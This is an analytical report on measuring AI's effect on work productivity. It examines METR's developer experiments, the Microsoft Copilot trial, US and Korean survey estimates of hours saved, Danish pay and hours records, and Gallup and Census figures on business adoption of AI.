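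Fixing the tasks in advance avoided a weakness of earlier trials, which had counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, because it tends to write longer code and makes it easy to split one change into several. Because a coin flip assigned the tasks, the two sets differed only by chance. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for this. Without the correction, the AI tasks would have appeared to take 34% longer.

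With the correction, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, so a task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean 48 minutes for the hour-long task. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists money for accurate predictions. They were even further off, expecting average time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

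### Why the developers misjudged AI's effect

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is a perfect match, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But to judge AI's effect, they also had to know how long the same task would take both with and without AI, and nobody did any task twice. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, which took anywhere from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference was easy to miss.

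That explains why an individual might get the answer wrong, but not why the errors were mostly in one direction. If the developers had merely been confused, their overestimates and underestimates would have roughly cancelled out. Their average estimate fell only from 24% to 20% after many hours of work with the tools. Most likely, they could not tell from experience how the tools affected their speed and fell back on what they had expected.

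METR calculated the 19% from times the developers logged themselves, so the measured result and the mistaken belief both came from the same people's reports. Developers can record how long a task took by checking a clock, but to say how AI changed that time, they have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Gallup's productivity question requires the same kind of guess.

METR's staff labeled what developers were doing in 84 hours of usable screen recordings, about ten seconds at a time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the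 time seem shorter. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

Interviews with system administrators in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) suggest another source of error. The administrators described spending time checking AI's output and rewriting prompts, work that evaluations of their productivity left out. They had also grown so used to AI's pace that they judged their manual work against it. Someone who does this will remember manual work as slower than it was, and so overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

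Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it did not help. They also knew their own code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI was unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors share. Several of these factors would not apply to a programmer starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and the researchers warned against generalizing.

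*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, shows how little one trial can settle. If results varied from setting to setting as much as they do in economics trials, AI's average effect on developers could plausibly be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The reanalysis puts the chance that early-2025 AI slowed developers down on average at between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

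### The follow-up experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, February 2026) reported that tasks now took less time with AI.

| Experiment and group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
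| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR writes the later results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means less time. This notation is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the follow-up as leaving the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", apparently because 19% and 18% look alike without their signs. The first estimate was that the group took 19% more time with AI, and the later one was that it took 18% less.

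Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR nevertheless thinks the true gain was probably larger than the table shows, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing from the data.

By late 2025 many developers did not want to work without AI, and some refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do so on half of their tasks, chosen by coin flip. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave reluctant developers less reason to accept the restriction.

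Held-back tasks can make the measured saving much too small. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 4% less time with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, METR will measure a saving of 4%. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of about half. The real distortion was probably much smaller, since METR believes the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

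Other problems could have hidden some of the gain. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Time also became harder to track because many developers now used agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and did something else while the agent worked. Logging the whole wait as time spent on the agent's task would make AI look slower than it was.

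METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer about the direction of the change. It says newer models bring "material acceleration", whereas the early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down.

The 19% slowdown is therefore a historical result, and the tools have improved a great deal since. Early in 2026, METR reported that the best models were almost too capable for its expanded set of test tasks to measure, so it needed to design longer ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving quickly at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

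METR is now trying a study design that developers cannot undermine by holding back tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, gave all participants the same job of speeding up a program that adapts an existing AI model to a new purpose. It randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by the AI company Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI. But if changing models can make that much difference, a measurement from early 2025 is weak evidence about programmers today.

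### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of speed can overstate how much more value a worker produces. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mainly software engineers, researchers and academics. In the results, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question.

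The two answers can differ because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for the code but doesn't speed up the documents. The same work now takes six hours, so the engineer is 33% faster on those tasks (8/6 ≈ 1.33).

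Suppose the engineer still works eight hours, split equally between the two activities. The day now produces four documents and eight pieces of code, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain measured on the new tasks is 50%. The gain in value falls between the two figures if the engineer knows how much AI helps with each task and divides the day to get the most value. For example, if value is the square root of documents times pieces of code, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

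The gap widens when AI greatly reduces the time a task takes. METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the rest of the week, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + (30 × 0.1), or 3.9, weeks without it. The academic can truthfully claim to be 3.9 times as fast, but if nobody much needed the website, the work is worth little more than before. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for projects that people take on only because AI has made them so much quicker. The research group Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates of how long engineers' AI-assisted code would have taken to write by hand. Those estimates exaggerate the real gain because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

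People who report saving time with AI do not necessarily report producing more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers about both and found almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output. Thirty-six percent of users said their output had fallen. Many of them blamed their inexperience with the tools, so the correlation may strengthen with practice.

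METR's survey is weak evidence about the actual size of the gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents answered at least two of the value questions with a figure of ten times or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

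The respondents' memories of 2025 are also suspect. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first experiment, in which METR measured a slowdown. Most of them were different people doing different work, so they could still be right. But their estimate is close to that of the developers in the experiment, who believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is the same as working 1.25 times as fast. METR (2026) was similarly cautious in its review of a risk report by Anthropic, giving little weight to a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

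### The Microsoft Copilot trial

Programmers are a small part of the workforce, and a much larger experiment covers ordinary office work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. The researchers followed them for six months. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but they used activity logs that Microsoft's programs record automatically rather than anyone's opinion of Copilot.

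Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by an average of 1.3 hours, including people who seldom or never used it. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%.

The researchers got the 3.6-hour figure by dividing the effect of receiving a license, 1.3 hours, by the increase in regular use that the licenses caused. The published figures imply that this increase was about 36 percentage points, and 1.3 divided by 0.36 is about 3.6. Chance alone decided who received a license, so this method avoids mixing Copilot's effect with the habits of people who take to new tools, which would be a problem in comparing regular users with everyone else. The calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

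Workers with Copilot answered about as many emails as before and were no slower to reply. Regular users also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, and spent less time on email outside working hours. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. Workers finished documents they wrote with colleagues up to 25% sooner, but the time documents took overall did not clearly change, and the number they completed changed little.

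Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can reorganize their inbox on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten meetings. Very few participants had many colleagues with Copilot, since each firm could buy only 300 licenses. The trial therefore shows the effect of giving AI to scattered individuals, and could miss benefits that appear only when a whole team changes how it works.

It also doesn't measure productivity. The logs don't record the quality of the work or what people did with the hours they saved. Some of the saving may not be real, because time on email counted only once someone opened a message in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. A worker who instead read a summary of the same messages in Copilot's separate chat window would have appeared to spend less time on email.

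According to a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), only 38% of workers with a license used the tool in an average week. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted their use better than how they had worked before the trial. Dillon and colleagues could not tell why, but they mention training and management as possible reasons. The companion report adds that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial, because anyone in it had a 50% chance of getting no license. The average saving might have been different if those workers had taken part.

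### How far the experiments apply to Gallup's respondents

Subtracting METR's roughly 40-point error from Gallup's 65% would be a mistake, because the 65% is a share of people, not an amount of time. An error in estimating time changes the 65% only if it leads someone to report a gain that does not exist.

People in METR's first experiment thought AI sped them up when it actually slowed them down, but this kind of mistake is most likely when the true effect is small or negative. If AI cuts an employee's working time by 10% and they believe it cuts it by 30%, they greatly overestimate the effect but can still correctly tell Gallup that it is positive. As the tools improve and true gains grow, fewer people should get the direction wrong. METR's evidence for a large gap between believed and measured speed also comes from only 16 people using early-2025 tools, and its report on the second experiment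 does not include a new comparison of the two.

In one respect, Gallup's respondents are less able to judge their speed than METR's developers were. The developers had recently done similar tasks with and without AI and had logged the time for each. Most employees have no such records and may not have worked without AI for months. But many of them use it for simpler tasks. Someone who drafts a routine letter in five minutes instead of thirty would notice the difference without a log. Few employees know their material as thoroughly as the developers knew their code, so AI may also help them more.

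That last point has some support outside programming, though the results are mixed. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment on design tasks that found time savings of 20% overall. Most of the gain came from product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Professional designers had no statistically significant saving overall and saved time only on the most complex task.

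Of these experiments, the Copilot trial has the participants most like Gallup's office workers, and it makes a modest benefit believable. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 hours is about 3% and 3.6 hours is 9%, which would fit the "somewhat positive" rating that most of Gallup's satisfied respondents chose. Today's tools are also far more capable than the Copilot of 2023 and 2024. But the trial included only people who used Microsoft's office programs heavily, at large firms keen to try AI. It offers little guidance about the nurses, drivers and shop workers in Gallup's sample, or about employees who give a positive rating without using AI themselves.

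Together, the experiments make it likely that many of the 65% are right that AI helps them, but they cannot show how many are wrong. They give much less reason to trust workers' estimates of *how much* it helps. This is a bigger problem for national estimates of hours saved than for Gallup's finding, because those estimates require workers to estimate the size of the gain.

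## How many working hours AI saves

By US workers' own estimates, generative AI saved about 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job, including the majority who had not used generative AI that week. The estimate comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask how large the gain is, while Gallup asks only whether AI's effect is good or bad, so their small figure is compatible with Gallup's 65%. It is harder to find out what happens to the saved time. In Denmark, where researchers could compare workers' answers with payroll records, AI had made no detectable difference to users' pay or hours by the end of 2024.

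### The question and the calculation

Respondents report how many hours they worked in the previous week and whether they used generative AI for their job. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a post by the three economists on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis website, gives the wording of the next question, in which AI users imagine the same week without generative AI and estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken. They choose from ranges between less than one extra hour and more than four.

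The economists then divide each user's saved hours by the hours that person worked. Someone who worked 40 hours and would have needed two more without AI has saved 5%. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the data series that holds the results, Bick, Blandin and Deming count people who did not use generative AI as saving no time. The national figure therefore depends on both how many people use AI and how much time each user saves.

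The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. Of all work hours, generative AI assisted 6.3% and saved 2.2%.

A 2.2% saving in a 40-hour week is about 53 minutes per worker. Since only 39.2% of workers produced that saving, the average per user is 53 ÷ 0.392, or about 135 minutes (roughly 2.2 hours) a week. That is 5.6% of working time for a user who works average hours.

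If people used AI for 6.3 of every 100 work hours and saved 2.2 hours, each hour of use saved roughly 21 minutes, so work that took an hour with AI would have taken about 81 minutes without it. The 6.3% is the least certain of the three results, because the economists estimate it from people's answers about how many days they used AI and roughly how long they used it each day. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) could narrow the share of work hours assisted by AI in late 2024 only to between 1% and 7%.

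### More users, but little more saved by each

The share of hours saved has grown by about half since the series began.

| Quarter | Share of all US work hours saved |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% |

Nearly all of this growth came from new users. In late 2024, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 27% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and it saved 1.4% of all working hours. Dividing the hours saved by the share of people using AI gives an average saving of 5.2% of hours per user, compared with 5.6% in mid-2026. The average user's saving barely changed in that year and a half, although the tools improved a lot.

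The FRED Blog adds that existing users are relying more heavily on AI, which fits the data on hours of use. The share of work hours assisted by AI rose by about half, from 4.1% to 6.3%. But over roughly the same period, the share of hours saved rose by only 38%, from 1.6% to 2.2%, so people saved slightly less time per hour of use than before.

A steady flow of new users may be holding down the average time saved, which could hide growing savings among experienced users. In their research on tasks, Bick and colleagues found that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their work than newer users do. The survey's answer ranges could also hide growing savings, because a user whose saving grows from five hours to ten stays in the top range.

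The time AI saves has grown much faster in some occupations than on average. In business and financial jobs, Bick and colleagues estimated that AI saved 1.5% of working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 3.2% a year later.

### How 65% can report a gain when the average is 2.2%

The workers in Gallup's 65% could all be right that they gained, because the 2.2% is an average of hours saved over all workers, including the many who save none. Gallup's May figures imply that about 8 of every 100 US employees work for an employer that has adopted AI and call its effect on their productivity extremely positive. Another 23 call it somewhat positive. Suppose that the 8 save five hours a week each and the 23 save two. Together they save 86 hours, which is 2.2% of the 4,000 hours that 100 employees work in a 40-hour week. The real savings per person must be a little lower than these invented figures,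 because AI users at other employers also contribute to the national total.

The spread of savings among users looks similar. In November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed, 33% of users reported saving an hour or less in the previous week, 26% two hours, 20% three hours, and 21% four or more. These shares are approximate because the economists later revised their 2024 results after changing the order of the questions. About six in ten users therefore reported saving two hours or less, which is at most 5% of a 40-hour week and could fairly be described as "somewhat positive."

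The average is also small because most people still use AI for only a small part of their work. Between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped them with. For more than 40% of tasks, over a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it. But fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of AI users, and no task has more than 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. If AI assists only 6.3% of work hours, doubling everyone's speed in those hours would save only 6.3%.

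People may also save less time per hour of use as they use AI more. In 2024, computing and mathematical workers used AI in nearly 12% of their work hours and saved 2.5%, or about 13 minutes per hour of use. Personal service workers used it in 1.3% of their hours and saved 0.4%, or about 18 minutes per hour of use. This is possibly because people start with the tasks where AI helps most and move on to others where it helps less. The service workers' figures are so small that rounding alone could account for some of the difference.

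### Errors in both directions

The 2.2% figure also relies on self-reports, and METR's first experiment showed that such estimates can be far off. A user who saves one hour but reports three inflates the total by two hours.

The question also gives people no way to report that AI slowed them down, because the lowest range is less than one extra hour. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, which the Bank of Korea funded, workers could report lost time. In May and June 2025, 5,512 Korean workers estimated how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took. About half of the AI users had savings close to zero, and a small group had lost time.

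Korean users saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged across all workers. The US figure for the same quarter was 1.8%, although the share of Korean workers who had used generative AI in the previous week (37%) was close to the most recent US share. Part of the gap could arise because the Korean survey let people report lost time and asked about each task separately instead of asking for one total. The two countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the US question inflates the result.

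The US question also pushes the estimate down because its top range, four hours or more, has no upper limit. If everyone in that range in November 2024 had saved exactly four hours, and everyone who reported an hour or less had saved between half an hour and an hour, the average would be between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. The St. Louis Fed published an average of 2.2 hours for a 40-hour week, so the economists appear to count people in the top range as saving little more than four hours each. Much of the time saved by the heaviest users would then go uncounted.

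Those users could affect the average a lot. In Northeastern University's summer 2026 survey, Lazer and colleagues found that 33% of workers use AI at least monthly and save an hour or more a week, including 9% who save eight hours or more. Even if the 9% saved exactly eight hours each and the other 24% exactly one, the average over all workers would be 58 minutes a week, compared with 53 minutes in the Real-Time Population Survey. The actual average in the Northeastern survey must be higher than 58 minutes.

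However, the Northeastern researchers recruited respondents through an online survey marketplace, filling quotas for age, gender and race rather than sampling at random. A few respondents claiming very large savings would be enough to raise the average.

Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI saves workers up to an hour a day. An hour is 12.5% of an eight-hour day, more than twice the average saving among AI users in the Real-Time Population Survey. But the estimate covers only people who use AI at companies that have adopted it, and an hour is the top of the range. Applying it to the whole workforce would repeat the mistake people made when they treated Gallup's 65% as a share of all US workers.

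Some productivity gains don't show up as saved time. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), an article based on an interview with Bick, describes a worker who uses AI to improve a product without finishing it sooner, and a firm that automates a task completely and lays off the people who did it. The firm becomes more productive, but no employee is left to report the time saved.

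### What workers do with the saved time

In Gallup's November 2026 article, Kemp reported that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing but mostly notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

That pattern is believable, because writing and searching are also the most common uses of AI in Gallup's data. It also matches the activity logs from the Microsoft Copilot trial, where time on email fell and time in meetings stayed the same. But the frequent users described their work before AI from memory. We also can't tell from the drop in writing hours what they did with that time instead. The unchanged mental effort weakly suggests that many did not simply get an easier day.

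The best direct evidence on the gap comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed workers in Denmark in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they used the time saved for other tasks. About 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. The shares add up to more than 100% because people could do more than one of these.

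By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* concludes that Korean workers take the time they save mainly as leisure during working hours, since people who saved more time did not produce more. This would explain why satisfaction with work rose with time saved although output did not. But the share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, about a third of the 3.8% they saved. Unless they used the rest to shorten their workdays, much of it must have gone back into work of some kind.

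The two studies also collected their evidence differently. The Danish workers described what they did with the time they saved, and few people like to say in a survey that they spent it relaxing. The Korean workers reported their total hours and their active working hours, which revealed idle time without requiring them to explain it. Leisure is therefore probably more common than the Danish answers suggest and less dominant than the Korean paper concludes.

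Bick expects the leisure to be temporary. "Sooner or later, firms will realize it," Bick told the St. Louis Fed, and will then expect more output from people who have the tools. Some employers may already expect more. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers at workplaces where almost everyone uses AI say their employer has expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. AI did not necessarily cause this difference, since employers with high expectations may also push AI hardest.

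If employers expect more, AI users could work longer days despite saving time on each task. *The goal can't simply be AI usage* (Moore, 2026) covers a report that people using AI work up to 90 extra minutes a day. That figure is a maximum, not the typical worker's experience. People with too much to do also have the strongest reason to try AI, so long hours may just as easily lead to AI use as result from it.

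### Pay and hours records in Denmark

The Danish study goes further than these surveys because it links workers' answers to official records. The researchers worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which can reach every resident through a digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers, and about 25,000 responded each time. Monthly tax data gave each worker's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched.

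Chatbots could not have caused the pay gaps between their users and similar workers who don't use them, because the gaps were about as large before ChatGPT existed. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor had such encouragement, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more.

Humlum and Vestergaard estimated any later effect using difference-in-differences, a method in which they measured how users' pay changed after November 2022 and subtracted the change for comparable non-users. If users' pay had risen by 8% and non-users' by 6%, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. The actual estimates were close to zero for both earnings and hours, and precise enough to exclude average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect on the earnings of daily users, or of people who said chatbots saved them more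 than an hour a day.

An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reached the same conclusion with data from a shorter period. Humlum and Vestergaard reported average time savings of 3% and ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%. The March 2026 update has a wider margin, so it allows for slightly larger effects. It also focuses more on how work has changed inside firms, which explains the new title.

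The time savings could be real even though pay has not changed. If a 3% saving had raised pay by 3%, the researchers would have noticed, but the updated study cannot rule out a 1.5% raise, which is what workers would have received if half the saving had reached their pay. Employers may not know about the saved time or may keep the benefit, and some workers may be content with an easier job at the same salary. Humlum and Vestergaard also consider that workers may overestimate how much chatbots help them, but they doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the workers themselves recognize that AI has not affected their earnings.

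The hours result is evidence only against the idea that users have cut their official working hours, or that AI has added many paid ones. An extra 90 minutes every workday would lengthen a 40-hour week by almost a fifth. But recorded hours would not change for a salaried employee who finishes early and stays at the desk, or for one who answers email unpaid in the evening.

The one change in the records is that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation since ChatGPT arrived, especially into IT support and office work. Those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation to earn more, so AI explains at most part of that difference. It may have helped some of them by supplying knowledge they would otherwise have needed years to acquire.

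These records end in 2024, when AI tools were far more limited and workers had far less experience with them. Denmark resembles the United States in how many workers use AI and how easily firms can hire and fire, but the survey covers only 11 occupations and leaves out every one where chatbots have little use. If AI had raised pay anywhere by 2024, it should have done so first in these 11 occupations.

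### Time spent checking and redoing AI's work

AI also creates work, including checking its output. Among Danish chatbot users, about 18% of those whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8% of those whose employers did nothing to promote them. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of these tasks and found that 35% involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, while another 26% involved fitting AI into existing systems and routines. These percentages are shares of tasks and don't measure how much time workers spent on them.

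Integration work should shrink once the tools are in place. Checking will probably last longer because it grows with the amount of AI output, although more reliable tools should require less checking per document.

Employer training seems to affect this balance. In the United States, Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of AI users with formal training save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. In Denmark, workers who received training but no encouragement to use AI reported smaller benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such courses aim to prevent misuse, and ethics and compliance tasks were especially common among trained workers. Training of this kind could easily leave employees slower than training in how to use a chatbot well.

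For some tasks, AI adds more work than it saves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* covers 156 tasks, each done by at least 30 respondents. The time spent fell for 140 of them, with the largest reductions in problem-solving and data analysis. It rose for ten, mainly tasks that involve physical coordination or customer complaints. An automatically written reply may do little to help an angry customer, and the employee then still has to deal with the complaint.

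The 2.2% should already account for the time workers spend checking their own AI output. If AI drafts a report in ten minutes and the worker spends 40 minutes correcting it, all 50 minutes count as part of the worker's hours. A careful respondent would compare those 50 minutes with the time needed to write the report without AI.

The time other people spend checking AI's work is a bigger problem for the estimate. Suppose an analyst saves an hour by having AI write a memo, and a colleague who never uses AI spends 40 minutes finding the memo's mistakes. The firm saves only 20 minutes, but the estimate counts the analyst's full hour because Bick, Blandin and Deming assign zero savings to every non-user.

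Among Danish teachers who have never used a chatbot, 10% have new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to how their students use it. Across all 11 occupations studied, 4% of non-users report new work of some kind.

The national saving averages 53 minutes a week per worker, which is less than 11 minutes per working day. If the average worker lost that much time correcting other people's AI drafts or reading emails that AI had made longer, the net gain would be zero, even if every user had answered the survey honestly. The survey could measure these losses with a question for everyone, including people who never use AI, about how much time they spent on other people's AI output.

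## How many businesses have adopted AI

Published estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about 25% to nearly 90%. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which has the most representative sample of American firms. In Gallup's August 2026 survey, 49% of employees said their organization had adopted AI. Both figures can be right, because large employers are more likely to use AI and employ most of the people. Businesses seem to have adopted AI later than their workers did, but by August the gap in Gallup's data was only four points, and part of that gap comes from how Gallup asks the question.

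### Gallup's two series

The table compares employees' own use of AI with what they report about their organizations.

| Survey | Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | Employees who say their organization has adopted AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 37% | 8 |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 38% | 8 |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 41% | 9 |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 47% | 5 |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 49% | 4 |

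Nearly all of the narrowing in the gap came between February and May 2026, when reported adoption jumped. Because Gallup rounds to whole percentages, the gap could have narrowed by anywhere from two to six points over the year.

A worker who asks a chatbot a few questions a year counts as using AI, and an employer with a single AI tool counts as having adopted it. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show whether workers or employers rely on AI more heavily.

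### The "don't know" answer

Until mid-2025, Gallup asked employees whether their organization had adopted AI and allowed only yes or no as an answer. Kemp explained in *AI Use at Work Rises* that this encouraged people who weren't sure to guess. Under this format, the share answering yes rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025. In August 2025 Gallup added a "don't know" option, and 23% of employees chose it. The yes share dropped to 37%, surely not because large numbers of employers had removed AI over the summer.

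The change to the adoption question made employers appear to fall behind their workers. In May 2025, 40% of employees used AI and 44% said their organization had adopted it. Three months later, the figures were 45% and 37%. The seven-point drop in reported adoption came from the change in the question, and Gallup warns that the old and new results are not comparable. A chart combining them would appear to show organizations abandoning AI while more of their employees were using it.

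The share of unsure employees has since stayed at about a fifth. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* put it at 21% at the end of 2025, and it was 20% in May 2026. Unsure employees count in the total but not as a yes, so they lower the adoption figure. Under the old format, which had no "don't know" option, some of them would guess yes. The yes share fell by seven points when 23% of employees could first say they didn't know, which suggests that about three in ten of the unsure had been guessing yes. Three-tenths of May 2026's 20% is six points. Adding that to the 47% who said yes gives 53%, one point more than the share of employees who used AI that month, so the old question would probably have shown no gap by May.

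In May 2026, 47% of employees said their organization had adopted AI and about 33% said it had not. Excluding those who were unsure, 59% worked for an adopter. The share for the whole workforce is probably lower, because unsure employees are not typical. In August 2025, 26% of individual contributors did not know whether their organization had adopted AI, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Part-time, on-site and frontline workers were also less sure, and fewer people use AI in frontline industries such as retail and manufacturing.

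Employees who don't know whether their company has adopted AI may work for one that has adopted it without telling them, or for one that hasn't adopted it. Gallup cannot distinguish these cases by asking employees. In its August data, only 26% of employees said their organization had communicated a clear plan for AI, which shows how little many employers say about it.

The share of employees answering "don't know" held steady, which Kemp took as a sign that the spring jump was real growth in adoption, not employees becoming better informed. If only awareness had improved, that share should have shrunk. Instead, the share answering no fell from about 39% to 33%. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because some employees who used to say no may have been wrong and later found out. A survey of the businesses themselves gives better support.

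### How the Census Bureau counts adopters

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers US businesses with employees, except farms. Census splits its sample of about 1.2 million firms into six panels of roughly 200,000 and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the same questions every 12 weeks for a year. One question is whether the business used AI in the last two weeks.

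The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI in the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026. The share has since risen. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the health care consultancy Kent Applied reproduces the Census results, gives 24.6% for the two weeks that ended on October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025.

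These results support Kemp's view of the spring. The Census share averaged about 18% in February and 20% in May, a rise of roughly 13%. Gallup's adoption figure rose 15% between its February and May surveys. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so such similar growth would be an odd coincidence if the employees Gallup surveyed had only become better informed.

The Census survey has weaknesses too. Only about 10% of the firms responded during the winter of 2025 to 2026, according to a poster on the survey by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026). That still left some 117,000 businesses, so sampling error is small, but firms that answer government questionnaires may differ from those that don't. The person who fills in the form also may not know whether colleagues use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares several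 surveys, reports that 10% to 11% of respondents chose "do not know" in late 2025. The Census survey counts these respondents in the total, as Gallup's does, which lowers the percentage reported as using AI.

### Two changes to the Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to ask whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write advertisements should have answered no to the first version and yes to the second.

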